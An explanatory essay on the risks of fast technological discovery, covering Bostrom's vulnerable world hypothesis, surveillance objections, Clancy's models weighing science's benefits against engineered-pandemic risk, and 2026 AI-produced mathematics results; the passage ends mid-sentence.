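# Risks of fast technological discovery: accident, misuse and social disruption

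## Three ways discovery can end badly, and why speed matters

Fast technological discovery can cause harm when it gives people new powers before they learn to manage them. Research has produced vaccines, antibiotics and anaesthetics, but also nerve gas and the hydrogen bomb. The study of these risks draws on biology, economics, moral philosophy and the history of nuclear physics, and its central question is how quickly a society should pursue new discoveries. That question became more pressing in 2026 because artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to carry out parts of research on their own and in large quantities.

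### Why nobody can sort research beforehand

A state can forbid research whose purpose is dangerous, such as making nerve agents in private laboratories. But a policy of funding safe research and forbidding the dangerous kind does not work for exploration, meaning research and invention whose results, including their dangers, nobody knows in advance.

A committee screening research proposals for danger in 1938 would have had no reason to stop the experiment that revealed nuclear fission. Five years earlier, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, had dismissed the idea of power from atoms as moonshine. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and looked for elements close to uranium in weight. They found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Within weeks, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained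 that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy.

Once fission had been discovered, no one could withdraw the finding. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that fission might sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish their measurements. A group in Paris published anyway. Secrecy can delay others, and skills do disappear when the people who have them retire. But once people know that something is possible, every later group knows where to look. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its own bomb four years after the United States.

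*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes the general form of this difficulty, which policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A government can shape a technology cheaply only before it has spread, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive, or the catastrophe has already happened.

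### Accident, misuse and destabilisation

An accident is unintended harm from research or a new technology. In the late nineteenth century, alternating-current power lines spread through New York City without regulation, and a cluster of deaths followed. Clarke and Whittlestone cite these deaths as an early case of a technology spreading faster than the rules for it.

Misuse is deliberate harm done with knowledge or tools that discovery made available. German chemists looking for better insecticides discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938. In 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

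Destabilisation is harm caused when new technology changes incentives, power or livelihoods faster than institutions adjust. Several of the men who drafted the American constitution in 1787 expected slavery to die out. In 1793 Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that strips seeds from cotton fibre, made a hardy variety of cotton profitable across the South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The gin was not the only cause, but it made slavery more profitable for planters, and the country did not abolish slavery until after a civil war.

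Accidents, misuse and destabilisation are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Better containment and testing reduce accidents but do little to stop someone who intends harm. Neither these measures nor policing helps much with destabilisation, where everyone involved may be acting lawfully and even sensibly.

Fission led to all three. Its accidents included the death of the Los Alamos physicist Louis Slotin in 1946, after his hand slipped during an experiment with a plutonium core; the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which was far more powerful than its designers had predicted; and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people. That was misuse in the sense used here, which means deliberate harm, whether or not it was justified. Destabilisation came once two hostile governments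 had such weapons and each had reason to fear that the other would strike first. Washington and Moscow did not set up a direct line for crises until 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test and a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Fission also powers the reactors that supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. A great deal of science is dual-use, meaning that its knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to help develop new treatments for disease, but they also warn that faster progress in biotechnology could let people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens.

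Humanity could recover from nearly all the harms described so far, but not from an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. No discovery has yet caused one, so estimates of its likelihood rely far more on argument and analogy than on counting past cases.

### The level of technology and the speed of discovery

Disputes about the speed of discovery are often actually about the level of technology. The level is what people can make and do at a given time, and the speed is how fast those abilities grow. If all research stopped today, the world would still have hydrogen bombs.

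Two kinds of risk correspond to this difference. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, the danger of nuclear war recurs every year that large arsenals exist and nobody has found a way to make them safe. Transition risk comes from making a discovery or introducing a technology, and it ends once that is done. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists on the project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the test permanently ended that worry.

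Researchers usually express state risk as a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Even a small rate adds up over decades. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%.

Speed affects these risks in three ways. The first is that researchers run more experiments each year. If one experiment in a million goes badly wrong, a world that runs ten times as many experiments a year will have such accidents ten times as often. This raises the risk in any given year, but if the list of experiments is fixed, the total risk stays the same and the accidents happen sooner. The effect therefore matters most to people who care mainly about the coming decades, or who think the list has no end.

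Speed also leaves less time to build safeguards before a discovery comes into wide use. Suppose a dangerous technique becomes cheaply available 15 years after its first demonstration, and the laws, inspectors and countermeasures take ten years to put in place. The safeguards are then ready five years early. If the technique spreads twice as fast and the safeguards still take ten years, they are two and a half years late. Clarke and Whittlestone call the general difficulty the pacing problem and give several reasons for it: developers know more than regulators, technology companies pay better than governments, and interest groups lobby to keep the rules that suit them. Research also speeds up some safeguards, such as vaccines, so the gap need not widen in every field, but treaties and legislation are harder to speed up.

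Faster discovery can also reduce risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the next discovery would end the 0.2% annual hazard, reaching it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the accumulated risk from about 9.5% to 4.9%. This reduction depends on the next level being safer, which needs to be shown in each case.

When the risks are small, the total is roughly the sum of the transition risk of each discovery and, for each level, the hazard rate multiplied by the years spent there. Faster discovery reduces those years but may raise the transition risks. In the invented example, if the discovery that ends the hazard carries a transition risk of 2% when people make it slowly, the slow path has a total risk of about 11.3%. The fast path is safer if haste raises the transition risk to 5% (total 9.6%) and more dangerous if haste raises it to 8% (total 12.5%).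 The two paths are equally risky when haste raises it to just under 7%. Informed people who accept all three effects still disagree about the total, in large part because nobody has measured the real quantities.

### AI systems that do research

AI could speed up science by making researchers more productive, freeing more people to become researchers, increasing the money available for research, or doing the research itself. Clarke and Whittlestone thought the last would matter most, since software is easy to copy and can run at all hours. Their example of an AI research assistant at the time was a tool for literature reviews and brainstorming.

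Four years later the human part may be much smaller. *Quo Vadis?*, by the philosopher Jedlička (2026), argues that it can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, but also lists hallucination, opacity and limited robustness among the systems' continuing faults. One of the paper's categories covers systems that join AI reasoning to laboratory robots. OpenAI announced a large example in February 2026, saying that its model GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had run about 36,000 experiments on making proteins outside living cells.

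Mathematics has moved faster still. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026, according to its September 21 notice, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The notice credited the model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other open problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of its commercial ChatGPT Pro service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

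Much of this remains unverified. Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports 127 problems with such code, while OpenAI's repository says about 42% of the main results have it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

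A Lean proof guarantees only the statement in the code, so somebody must still confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet done so for the collection as a whole. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the Lean code and the written paper for Navier–Stokes do not correspond, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. The method is also hard to assess. OpenAI says that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it published prompts for only ten of them, and the model was still unreleased at the end of November.

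Larger claims followed. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, rests on consistent foundations. A committee of five physicists checked the Lean code against the problem and accepted the proof on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. One critic objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement expressly excludes existence proofs of this weak kind. On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. The next day OpenAI also claimed to have an optimal method for multiplying matrices. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47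 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that faster matrix multiplication could speed up AI training, if engineers can make it work on real hardware. It also found no public record of human mathematicians fully reviewing the conjecture's proofs.

None of this shows that AI will speed up the discovery of weapons or cures to the same degree. Mathematics needs no materials, animals or clinical trials, and a false theorem does not physically harm anyone. But the episode gives an unusually clear measurement of discovery outpacing its checks. Each result took hours of computing, and Hindustan Times estimates that it will probably take years to work out what the results amount to.

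Institutions were also working out their response as they went. The physicists' committee first withheld the Yang–Mills material, then released everything it held on November 25. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a policy of delay should come from an open discussion among physicists, which had not yet taken place. Withholding the material had also achieved little. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive documents like the one the committee was withholding.

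### Five views of how fast to go

Some forecasters now expect a century of progress in a decade, and there are five competing views on whether that is desirable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Defenders of faster science reply that its benefits to health and wealth are worth the dangers. Some economists argue that speed can even lower the total risk, because societies spend less time at dangerous levels of technology and become rich enough to pay for protection. Supporters of differential technological development care more about the order of discoveries than their pace, and would speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Others would slow discovery, at least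 in the most hazardous fields, until safeguards and institutions catch up.

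## The view that some discovery will devastate an ungoverned world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom builds a general argument on the irreversibility of discoveries such as fission. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. The balls drawn so far have made human life much better on the whole. None has been black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

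### "Easy nukes"

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this version of the 1930s, Leo Szilard discovers the method and wants to keep it secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt, and the government closes every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the government was afraid of. Some would work out the method and tell others, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

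The government might then try to remove the ingredients. But no civilisation can do without metal, and broken glass would remain long after a ban. Some people would destroy cities out of ideology, for ransom, or just to see what happened. In the outcome that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and can be executed on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more. The danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generators.

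This example doesn't show that such a technology exists. But the governments and laws of the 1930s would have been the same in both versions, so the real world escaped devastation because of a fact about nuclear physics that nobody had chosen.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom claims that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

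That condition has three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, global governance is too weak to reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

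"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

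Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold for devastation below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic political change. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but accepting it does not commit anyone to a claim about existential catastrophe.

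He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since institutions might change in time, and a vulnerability can also close when protective technology becomes affordable. Speed is not part of the hypothesis, since a world that invents slowly draws the same black ball later. Speed still matters because it affects whether the black ball or the new institutions come first.

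### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's four types correspond roughly to accident (type 0), misuse (type 1) and destabilisation (types 2a and 2b).

Type 0 is the hidden accident, in which a technology carries an unsuspected risk and devastates civilisation soon after its discovery. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter until the Earth is gone. Physicists calculate that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom worries more that such a calculation might be wrong, as the calculation for the Castle Bravo bomb was.

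Bostrom reserves type 0 for bad luck. Suppose that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would call that type 2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision. In a type 0 case, even perfectly coordinated leaders would weigh the benefits, go ahead and be wrong. Type 0 fits the hypothesis awkwardly, because neither better policing nor better cooperation would necessarily prevent the disaster.

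Type 1 covers technologies that would let many people cause mass destruction, as with easy nukes. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to count as Type 1. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

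Type 2a arises when a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s each superpower had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, notably missiles on submarines, so neither could safely strike first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, a nearby explosion easily destroys warheads, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whoever attacked first would then come through relatively unharmed, and each side could start a war because it feared the other would. In reality, Soviet submarines may have been less secure than strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where they were.

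In Type 2b, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the harms add up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3. People would not have to be especially selfish to do this. He suggests that a saving of less than 1% of income might persuade half the world's population to adopt a ruinous practice.

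### Why Bostrom does not propose to stop inventing

Bostrom considers stopping technological development to avoid a black ball "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technologies, so a complete stop would require nearly everyone to cease inventing. Enforcing that would mean permanent stagnation, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Delay also harms people alive now, a subject of his 2026 paper on timing.

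He does favour giving up particular lines of research. One example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to produce material for bombs. Such choices require some clue to how harmful a discovery will be before anyone makes it, and there was none before the barium experiment of 1938.

Several other measures help in some cases, but Bostrom thinks none is general enough. Secrecy cannot prevent independent rediscovery, and governments cannot restrict materials that are already in every home. Deterrence fails against people who do not care whether they are caught. Even changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from type 1 technologies, because some of them would need only one willing attacker. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by 5 or 10%.

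### What policing and global governance would have to do

To stop a type 1 attack, a state would have to notice anyone who began preparing one and intervene in time. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. He calls the device a "freedom tag", an intentionally Orwellian name. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police.

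Bostrom calculates that such a system could cover the whole world for about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI enables authoritarian rule, describes a dramatic reduction in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires.

Domestic policing does not help when the danger comes from states themselves. If a nuclear first strike became safe for the attacker, Bostrom would want a global authority that could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect every country as intrusively as necessary. That authority would also have to deal with governments that refused to police their own citizens. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single lax country would endanger everyone, even if it had refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy.

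The powers Bostrom has in mind are extreme but narrow. A state would need to suppress acts with near-perfect reliability, but only those that an overwhelming majority condemns. A global authority would need to settle only disputes that could end in devastation. He notes that one sufficiently dominant superpower would be enough for the purposes of the hypothesis. The authority need not be democratic or an international body.

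Bostrom doubts that there would be time to respond if the world waited until a specific black ball came into view. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might last only hours or days if, for example, a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. Faster discovery shortens the warning, which strengthens this part of his case.

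### How vulnerable, and to what

In *Which Future?* (February 2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable, and argues that the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, smaller groups could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

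This is an improvement, because Bostrom's hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. It sets no date, so a black ball could still come after any period without disaster. People can at least look for evidence of how much a given kind of destruction costs and how many groups could afford it.

Nielsen also questions Bostrom's assumption that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. Nielsen argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that almost all of them will never be invented. If so, what people find depends partly on where they choose to look, and a black ball could stay in the urn indefinitely.

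Nielsen is nevertheless more pessimistic than this suggests. He mainly fears "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and easily made technologies that would end humanity, a much higher threshold than the death of 15% of the population. He thinks it very likely that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would find such recipes. Humans work slowly and happened to discover the dangers known today. A superintelligence might uncover new ones ten or a hundred times faster, and defences would not automatically keep pace.

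No one has publicly identified a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen admits that whether people believe one exists depends heavily on their professional background. His closest historical case supports both sides. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, hinted in a 1974 book that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. But no private group has built a bomb, because doing so also takes fissile material, which the nuclear states still control reasonably well.

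### What a clean record can show

People have survived thousands of years of invention, but this offers limited reassurance about future discoveries, because survivors always look back on a history without extinction, whether they were safe all along or extremely lucky.

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival so far is evidence about the risk of extinction. Some argue that it is not, because no one could have observed any other outcome. Others compare it to the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, humanity's survival might be evidence that the risk was low.

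The puzzle also arises for natural disasters. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, examines whether life's survival for nearly 4 billion years shows that events able to destroy the planet are extremely rare. The paper deals with events unrelated to human activity, so even a firm answer would not settle the risk from inventions.

The problem is smaller for Bostrom's hypothesis, because an event that killed 15% of humanity would leave most people alive to remember it. No new technology has caused such an event, and that is evidence about the risk of devastation, even if it is poor evidence about the risk of extinction.

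A more serious weakness is that the draws are not alike. Some inventions become possible only after others, as Bostrom acknowledges, so the inventions within reach in 1850 may be a poor guide to those within reach now. Near misses offer some further evidence, but experts interpret them very differently. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability of nuclear war had been consistently very low.

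### Putting numbers on the urn

The simplest toy model uses Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If *n* draws have produced no black ball, the chance of at least one in the next *m* draws is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). The first difficulty in applying the formula is deciding what counts as a draw.

| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
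|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since modern technology took off | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | about 90% |

The range from 1% to 90% comes entirely from the choice of unit. Even so, in the model, a past without disaster is little reassurance if most draws are still to come. If discovery ran ten times as fast as in the second row, the next century would contain 1,000 draws and the chance of a devastating discovery would rise from 28% to 80%.

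But Laplace's rule assumes that the urn contains some black balls and treats every proportion of them as equally likely, so disaster becomes practically certain with enough draws. The estimate depends far more on this prior assumption than on the record. If we instead start with even odds that the urn contains no black balls, the estimate after 250 years without a disaster is about 0.1% rather than 28%.

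*Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) is a more elaborate attempt to quantify the global catastrophic risk from human ingenuity. It also starts from a conditional claim, that if Bostrom is right about the urn, somebody needs to assess the risk.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, holds that statistics cannot settle the hypothesis until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. It still offers about 1 in 500 million as a reasonable upper bound on the ratio of black balls to white ones, but does not show how it arrives at that figure. Even with a sound ratio, calculating the risk per century would require knowing how many balls people will draw in that time.

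### The surveillance objection

*Enlightenment Values* is strongest when it argues against stronger government as the remedy, because governments have come closest to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. According to the paper, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's.

A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress any innovation that might create rivals. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons and an AI system that watched everyone and could summon armed police. If a narrow group captured such a state, no outside power could correct it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely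 long time, with no competitors and with AI to entrench it.

Bostrom anticipates much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, that a captured world government might end political progress, and that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could show officials only the information they legitimately needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic after a disaster, and that even if the risk of tyranny did rise, accepting it might be worthwhile to prevent devastation.

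Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not claim that this settles the matter. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values*, one reader complained that the essay had mistaken this analysis for a recommendation. The essayist replied that Bostrom's policy summary calls for worldwide real-time surveillance as the general protection against black balls that anyone could use.

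They also disagreed about whether surveillance is necessary. The essayist pointed out that good vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered pandemic. The reader answered that a type 1 black ball devastates civilisation by default, so assuming one means assuming that such defences fail. That is correct, but it makes part of Bostrom's conclusion true by definition, and whether any real technology will meet that definition is still an empirical question.

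Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball that only a surveillance system could stop, and that the system would succeed half the time. Building it then lowers the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points. Leaving aside its other costs and benefits, the system is worth building only if it raises the risk of an equally bad tyranny by less than that. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, but history contains many murderous governments and no black balls, so there is better evidence for the danger of surveillance than for the danger it is meant to prevent.

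Some researchers hope to make the choice less stark. Nielsen wants surveillance limited by technology rather than by trust in officials. His examples are encrypted screening of DNA orders and nuclear inspections that verify a warhead without revealing its design. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this in general. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. That could keep officials from browsing through people's private lives, but it would not settle who chooses which acts to forbid.

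Narrower measures attract more agreement. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. *Enlightenment Values* also accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could reduce some dangers without creating a global state. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

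## The view that faster science is worth its risks

Slower research would delay beneficial technologies as well as dangerous ones. Between 1970 and 2019, world life expectancy rose from 56 years to almost 73, and average income nearly tripled after inflation. Schools, sewers and trade account for some of these gains, but people who favour faster science see discovery as the main cause. They think that those who worry about its dangers overlook the benefits that delay would postpone.

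The harm from delay is hard to see because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a drug had arrived ten years sooner, whereas a patient killed by a new drug is known and the death often leads to an inquiry. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors had no useful supply until the early 1940s. Millions of people died of bacterial infections in those years, and the drug would have saved many of them.

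In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) attributes about 56% of recent gains in life expectancy to science. The world's death rate has been falling by about 0.075 deaths per thousand people each year. If science accounts for 56% of that fall, one year's research eventually prevents about 340,000 deaths a year in a population of today's size.

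Supporters also doubt that caution makes people safer. In *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 essay in Faster, Please!, the policy writer James Pethokoukis argues that nobody can foresee every danger, and that rich, technologically advanced countries with adequate governments can solve problems as they come up. This argument is persuasive for dangers that leave time to respond, such as pollution or a faulty drug, but much weaker for a technology that would destroy a society before it could respond, which is what Bostrom fears.

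Clancy once thought the benefits of faster science were obvious. Economists of innovation usually take them for granted, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, that he had been frustrated when other people did not. He later decided that taking them for granted was a mistake, and tried to measure the benefits and dangers in the same units.

### A parent's choice

Clancy imagines a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions more effective. People become healthier and richer sooner, but terrorists also learn sooner how to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. The world then enters a "time of perils", when technology is dangerous and people do not yet have adequate protection from it. Clancy uses the term only for engineered pandemics. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system drive most AI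 progress.

He begins with a family whose child is born on the day the time of perils starts. From then on, everyone has an additional chance, *d*, of dying in an engineered pandemic each year. The child's parent cannot prevent the added risk, but can delay it by a year by pausing science for a year.

Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If a whole life is worth *U*, the child's expected loss is *dU*. A child who dies will never have children, so the grandchild loses another *dU*, and the total expected loss from the year of science is 2*dU*. The grandchild's own exposure does not change, because the time of perils starts before the grandchild's birth either way.

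Only the grandchild benefits, since discoveries take decades to reach most people. If a year of science improves a lifetime by a fraction *x* through income and *y* through health, it is worth (*x* + *y*)*U*. The costs and benefits are equal when

*d* = (*x* + *y*) / 2

To find *x*, Clancy uses a scale on which a year of healthy life is worth 2 at today's income, and a rise in income adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of new income to old. A 1% rise adds about 0.01, so one healthy year is worth as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people. He estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which adds about 0.0025 to a year worth 2. Dividing 0.0025 by 2 gives an *x* of 0.125%.

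Clancy derives the 0.25% from several estimates. He assumes that new technology raises incomes in the leading economies by about 1% a year. Roughly a quarter of patents cite scientific papers directly, and many others build on patents that do. He concludes that a year without science would slow technological progress by a quarter, though he admits that one step in the calculation is a bit arbitrary.

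For *y*, Clancy notes that life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He attributes 56% of that rise to science, or about 0.19 years, which lengthens a life by 0.261%. The 56% is also partly a judgement. He assumes that half of the gains come directly from science, and adds about 6 percentage points for science's contribution to economic growth.

The break-even risk is therefore (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2, or about 0.2% a year, which in today's population would mean about 16 million additional deaths every year. The parent should pause science only if the risk is higher than that. Clancy thinks the inputs are uncertain enough that the break-even could lie between 0.1% and 0.4%.

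Looking further ahead strengthens the case for science, assuming the benefits last. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, three lives depend on the child's survival, but two generations now enjoy the benefits, so the break-even rises to about 0.26%.

### From one family to the world

Clancy's full models add up the welfare of everyone on Earth, now and in the future, and compare a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. In his main scenario, the time of perils starts after 15 years.

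The benefits come much later. Clancy estimates that basic research takes about 20 years to produce technology in the leading economies, and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person. For example, world life expectancy in 2019 was about the same as US life expectancy in 1976. An engineered virus, by contrast, could spread worldwide within weeks or months.

He also discounts the future by 2% a year. The discount represents the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict what science will do, not a belief that future people matter less. Most of it, 1.6 percentage points, is the chance of AI that transforms society. Another 0.3 points cover other major economic breaks, and 0.08 points cover extinction from causes other than AI. A danger that arrives in 15 years therefore keeps 74% of its weight, while a benefit that arrives in 74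 years keeps 22%.

Clancy initially assumes that a pause changes neither the chance of such a break nor the value of what follows it, so what follows does not affect the comparison between the two worlds.

Clancy's simpler model gives a break-even of about 0.15% a year. It assumes that population grows at a constant rate, and it counts each person who is never born as a loss equal to an early death. A second model fixes the number of births, so that only early deaths count, and lets medical progress slow over time. This model's break-even is about 0.13%, although he elsewhere gives 0.12% for his preferred version. The result for ordinary deaths therefore depends little on how one values people who are never born.

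In the simpler model, engineered pandemics would have to kill 1% of humanity every six and a half years for the danger to outweigh the benefits. If the time of perils started next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even death rate would fall only to about 0.13% a year.

If the dangerous knowledge is already public and people need only better AI to use it, pausing science does not prevent the harm, so the year of research is worth having however great the danger is.

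### What the forecasters expected

Clancy takes his estimate of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future, and 80 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussion within their own group, after discussion with the other group, and after seeing other teams' arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

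Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in discussions over four months.

Superforecasters and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biosecurity experts.

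Clancy needs an annual risk of death, so he has to add several assumptions:

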